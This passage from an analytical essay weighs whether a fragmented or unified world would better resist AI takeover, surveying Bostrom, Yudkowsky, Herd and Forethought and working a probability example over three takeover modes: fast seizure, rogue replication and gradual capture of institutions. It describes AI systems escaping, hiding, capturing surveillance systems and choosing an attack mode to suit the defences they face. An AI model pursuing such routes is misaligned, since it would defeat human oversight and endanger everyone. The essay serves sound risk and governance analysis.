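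The Knight First Amendment Institute's follow-up, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, says that human attackers can cause harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI. An escaped AI would not have to wait either. Slow adoption is therefore a better reason for optimism about gradual capture, which requires institutions to adopt the AI, than about rogue replication.

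The follow-up also argues that limiting access to advanced AI would delay its spread by a few months at most, so governments should concentrate on making society more resilient, for example by helping hospitals and power companies find software flaws and by improving the screening of orders for synthetic DNA. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that this requires many decision-makers to work together, which the American government does badly. If it fails to protect hospitals and power companies, having many separate organisations may simply give an attacker many weak targets.

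### Positions that favour unity or close coordination

Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), imagines that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Even if very few people wanted to destroy a city, there would be enough of them to ruin civilisation. His hypothesis is that continued technological progress will eventually make devastation extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition:

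- states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from committing illegal acts
- no institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake
- people and states have many different motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves

Bostrom's reasoning resembles the argument about havens for rogue AI, though he is writing about technology in general and mentions AI weapons only as one possibility. If a single person could start a pandemic that killed billions, even one state that failed to supervise its citizens would endanger everyone. He also warns that only hours or days might pass between the discovery of such a danger and its use, too little time to negotiate a treaty or build a surveillance system.

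Making most people less dangerous would not help much in this situation. Bostrom suggests that halving the number of people willing to destroy civilisation might reduce the risk by only 5 or 10 percent, because nobody knows how many it would take to do so. Suppose the number needed could be anywhere from one to a million, with each power of ten equally likely. Halving the number of dangerous people would then make a difference in only about 5 percent of cases. Persuading half of the careless states to remove rogue AI might also achieve little if one remaining haven were enough for a takeover.

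Bostrom's general solution is extremely effective policing within states and global governance between them. He imagines everyone wearing a device with cameras and microphones, while AI looks for suspicious activity and alerts human officers. He calculates that this would cost $140 per person per year, less than 1 percent of world output. But a hostile AI could capture the system and use it to watch anyone who might resist.

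Bostrom acknowledges that a world government could be a single point of failure if a harmful ideology or interest group captured it, and he does not say whether the benefits outweigh the dangers overall. His argument does not strictly require a world government, since one superpower might be able to impose emergency measures on everyone else. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too much on governance.

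Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, call for an international halt to the development of superintelligence. *The three main doctrines* quotes an earlier argument by Yudkowsky that an AI could improve itself very quickly by human standards. He argued that people reacting to its actions would then be unlikely to restrain it, and that the first AI to improve itself this way might largely determine the future.

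If Yudkowsky is right, the number of states hardly matters once such an AI exists, but prevention is still a weakest-link problem, because one state that allowed a dangerous project to continue could undo the restraint of all the others. States therefore have a reason to coordinate closely even if no political arrangement could survive the attack.

A halt would also have to last. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that such restrictions become harder to enforce as better algorithms and cheaper hardware reduce the cost of building powerful AI. If a ban had a 98 percent chance of holding each year, its chance of lasting 30 years would be only about 55 percent. The ban could still be worthwhile if researchers used the time to learn how to make AI safe.

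Seth Herd also hopes for a worldwide moratorium, but for different reasons. In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, he assumes that takeoff is fairly slow and that researchers manage to make AI follow its owners' orders. A slow takeoff is dangerous in his scenario because the first advanced AI is too weak to stop all other projects safely. Its owners could try to stop them through hacking and surveillance, but they might fail or provoke a nuclear war. If they did nothing, more and more governments and companies would acquire AIs that could improve themselves.

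Eventually one owner might order its AI to hide, build factories and weapons, and attack. Herd thinks the first attacker would probably win, so every owner would have a reason to strike first. He compares this to the nuclear standoff, which has involved only nine states so far. If each owner had an independent 1 percent chance of ordering an attack in a given year, the chance of at least one attack that year would be about 9 percent with nine owners and 87 percent with two hundred.

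In Herd's scenario, a human rather than an AI seizes power, because the winning AI obeys its owner. The scenario is still a problem for people who think one aligned AI would make fragmentation safe, since an AI can be aligned with an owner who wants to dominate everyone else. Herd's pessimism depends on attackers being able to hide their preparations and overcome every defence. He suggests that a loose coalition of AIs and their owners might find hidden projects by monitoring the whole world, though people could lose their privacy as a result.

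### A multilateral project as an intermediate position

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) proposes a way to combine some of the advantages of unity and dispersal. It considers what should happen if AI improves so quickly that the first project to build AGI gains a decisive strategic advantage and becomes a world government in practice. It assumes that the project can control its AI, so the main danger is that one person or a small group could use the AI to rule everyone else.

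To reduce this danger, several democratic governments would control the project together. If one of them became authoritarian, the others could oppose it. Each country would have a fixed share of the votes, so that none could gain power by rapidly increasing its population, perhaps with digital citizens. The arrangement would expire after a set period, when the members would negotiate a permanent one with help from advanced AI. Countries outside the project would receive major benefits and credible promises that it would respect their sovereignty.

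Forethought claims that the possibility of a world government makes these features more desirable, not that this would be the best arrangement overall. It also identifies an important drawback of cooperation, which is that a multilateral project would be harder to threaten. If one country led the project alone, others might be able to demand access to the AI by threatening war or withholding parts needed to make chips. The members of a multilateral project might control the entire chip supply chain and have greater military power. Countries that joined to stop one government from becoming dominant could therefore make it more likely that the project itself would.

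The arrangement would also provide little protection against a misaligned AI. Ten governments could have equal votes and still rely on the same AI system for information. To act as independent checks, they would need separate experts and computers, and perhaps AI systems that the project had not built. Combining all their researchers in one project might also eliminate a competing AI that could have defended people. These objections matter less if the takeoff is so fast that no competitor could have survived.

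### A worked example of weighing the takeover modes

Most people are unsure what kind of takeover to expect, so they have to weigh the possibilities. Suppose an AI attempts a takeover, and someone assigns the three modes the weights and survival chances in the table, where "survival" means that people avoid the takeover.

| Takeover mode | Weight | Survival chance, fragmented world | Survival chance, unified world |
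|---|---|---|---|
| Fast seizure | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Rogue replication | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Gradual capture | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Weighted average | | 0.39 | 0.36 |

The fragmented world's average is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.8, or 0.39. The unified world's is 0.36, so the fragmented world is slightly better at resisting. If replication had a weight of 0.3 and capture a weight of 0.2, the fragmented world's average would be 0.36 and the unified world's 0.39.

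Fast seizure has no effect on which world is better at resisting, because both worlds have the same chance of surviving it. The comparison depends only on whether capture is more likely than replication, partly because the example gives each world the same advantage, 0.3, in the mode that suits it. If the fragmented world's chance of surviving replication were 0.2 instead of 0.5, capture would have to be more than twice as likely as replication for fragmentation to be better.

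The AI might also choose its mode, replication or capture, after seeing what defences it faced. It would then try replication against the fragmented world and capture against the unified one. Both worlds would have a survival chance of 0.5, because neither would face the mode it was better at resisting.

Now suppose the chance that any AI attempts a takeover is 0.4 in the fragmented world and 0.3 in the unified one, perhaps because racing makes developers less careful. With the weights in the table, the overall chance of a catastrophe is:

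- 0.4 × (1 − 0.39) = 0.244 in the fragmented world
- 0.3 × (1 − 0.36) = 0.192 in the unified world

The unified world is now safer because its advantage in preventing an attempt outweighs its slight disadvantage in resisting one. This would hold as long as the chance of an attempt in the unified world was below about 0.38.

Fast seizure also affects the comparison now, because preventing an attempt is most valuable when people are unlikely to survive it. If fast seizure keeps its weight of 0.5, the unified world is safer no matter how the other half is split between replication and capture. If fast seizure were impossible, the fragmented world would be safer whenever capture had more than two thirds of the weight.

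These results depend on the assumption that unification makes attempts less likely. If a unified world's only AI project had no competitors to expose its mistakes, the figures of 0.4 and 0.3 might be reversed. The chance of a catastrophe would then be 0.183 in the fragmented world and 0.256 in the unified one. People who disagree about fragmentation may therefore really be disagreeing about whether racing or the absence of outside critics makes developers more careless.

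### What the evidence of 2026 says about speed

Some recent measurements suggest that AI progress has sped up. METR estimates the length of tasks that an AI can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled person. *The three main doctrines* cites an earlier METR estimate that this length was doubling every seven months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) puts the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, which means the length grows about 17-fold in a year instead of about 3-fold.

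If AI were accelerating its own development, the doubling time should become shorter, but larger investments in chips and researchers could also shorten it. The trend alone is not enough to separate these causes. Researchers would also need to know how much progress developers would have made with the same budgets but no help from AI.

Epoch AI's capabilities index offers weaker evidence of continuing acceleration. The record score rose by roughly 8 points a year between GPT-4's release and September 2024, and has risen by about 14 points a year since. Progress therefore sped up, but its rate has been roughly constant since 2024, which does not look like an explosion. This is not conclusive, because a point on the index may not represent the same increase in ability at every level. AI assistance might also be keeping progress steady as the remaining problems become harder.

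Forecasts still vary widely. Two *AI 2027* authors have adjusted their estimate for superintelligence to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Forethought considers an intelligence explosion fairly likely but says that nobody knows how fast, sustained or concentrated it would be. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to gradually take over more AI research, with no sudden moment when it starts to improve itself.

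The economy has changed much more slowly than AI's test results. The Knight First Amendment Institute follow-up notes that economic growth has so far been about average and unemployment below 5 percent. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction of slow economic effects, though averages can hide large changes for particular groups of workers. These figures are also little evidence of how quickly an AI could attack, because an attacker could use new capabilities before most companies had adopted them.

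The evidence therefore makes a takeoff lasting many decades less plausible, but it does not show whether the final stages would take days or years, or how long an attack would take.

The other assumptions are even harder to infer from measurements of AI progress. A shorter doubling time does not show whether an AI would prefer to spread copies of itself or wait inside a ministry, whether different countries' AI systems would fail together, or whether any of them would defend people. Nor does it show how well a unified authority's courts, armed forces and agencies could resist capture, which is untested because no such authority has ever governed the whole world.
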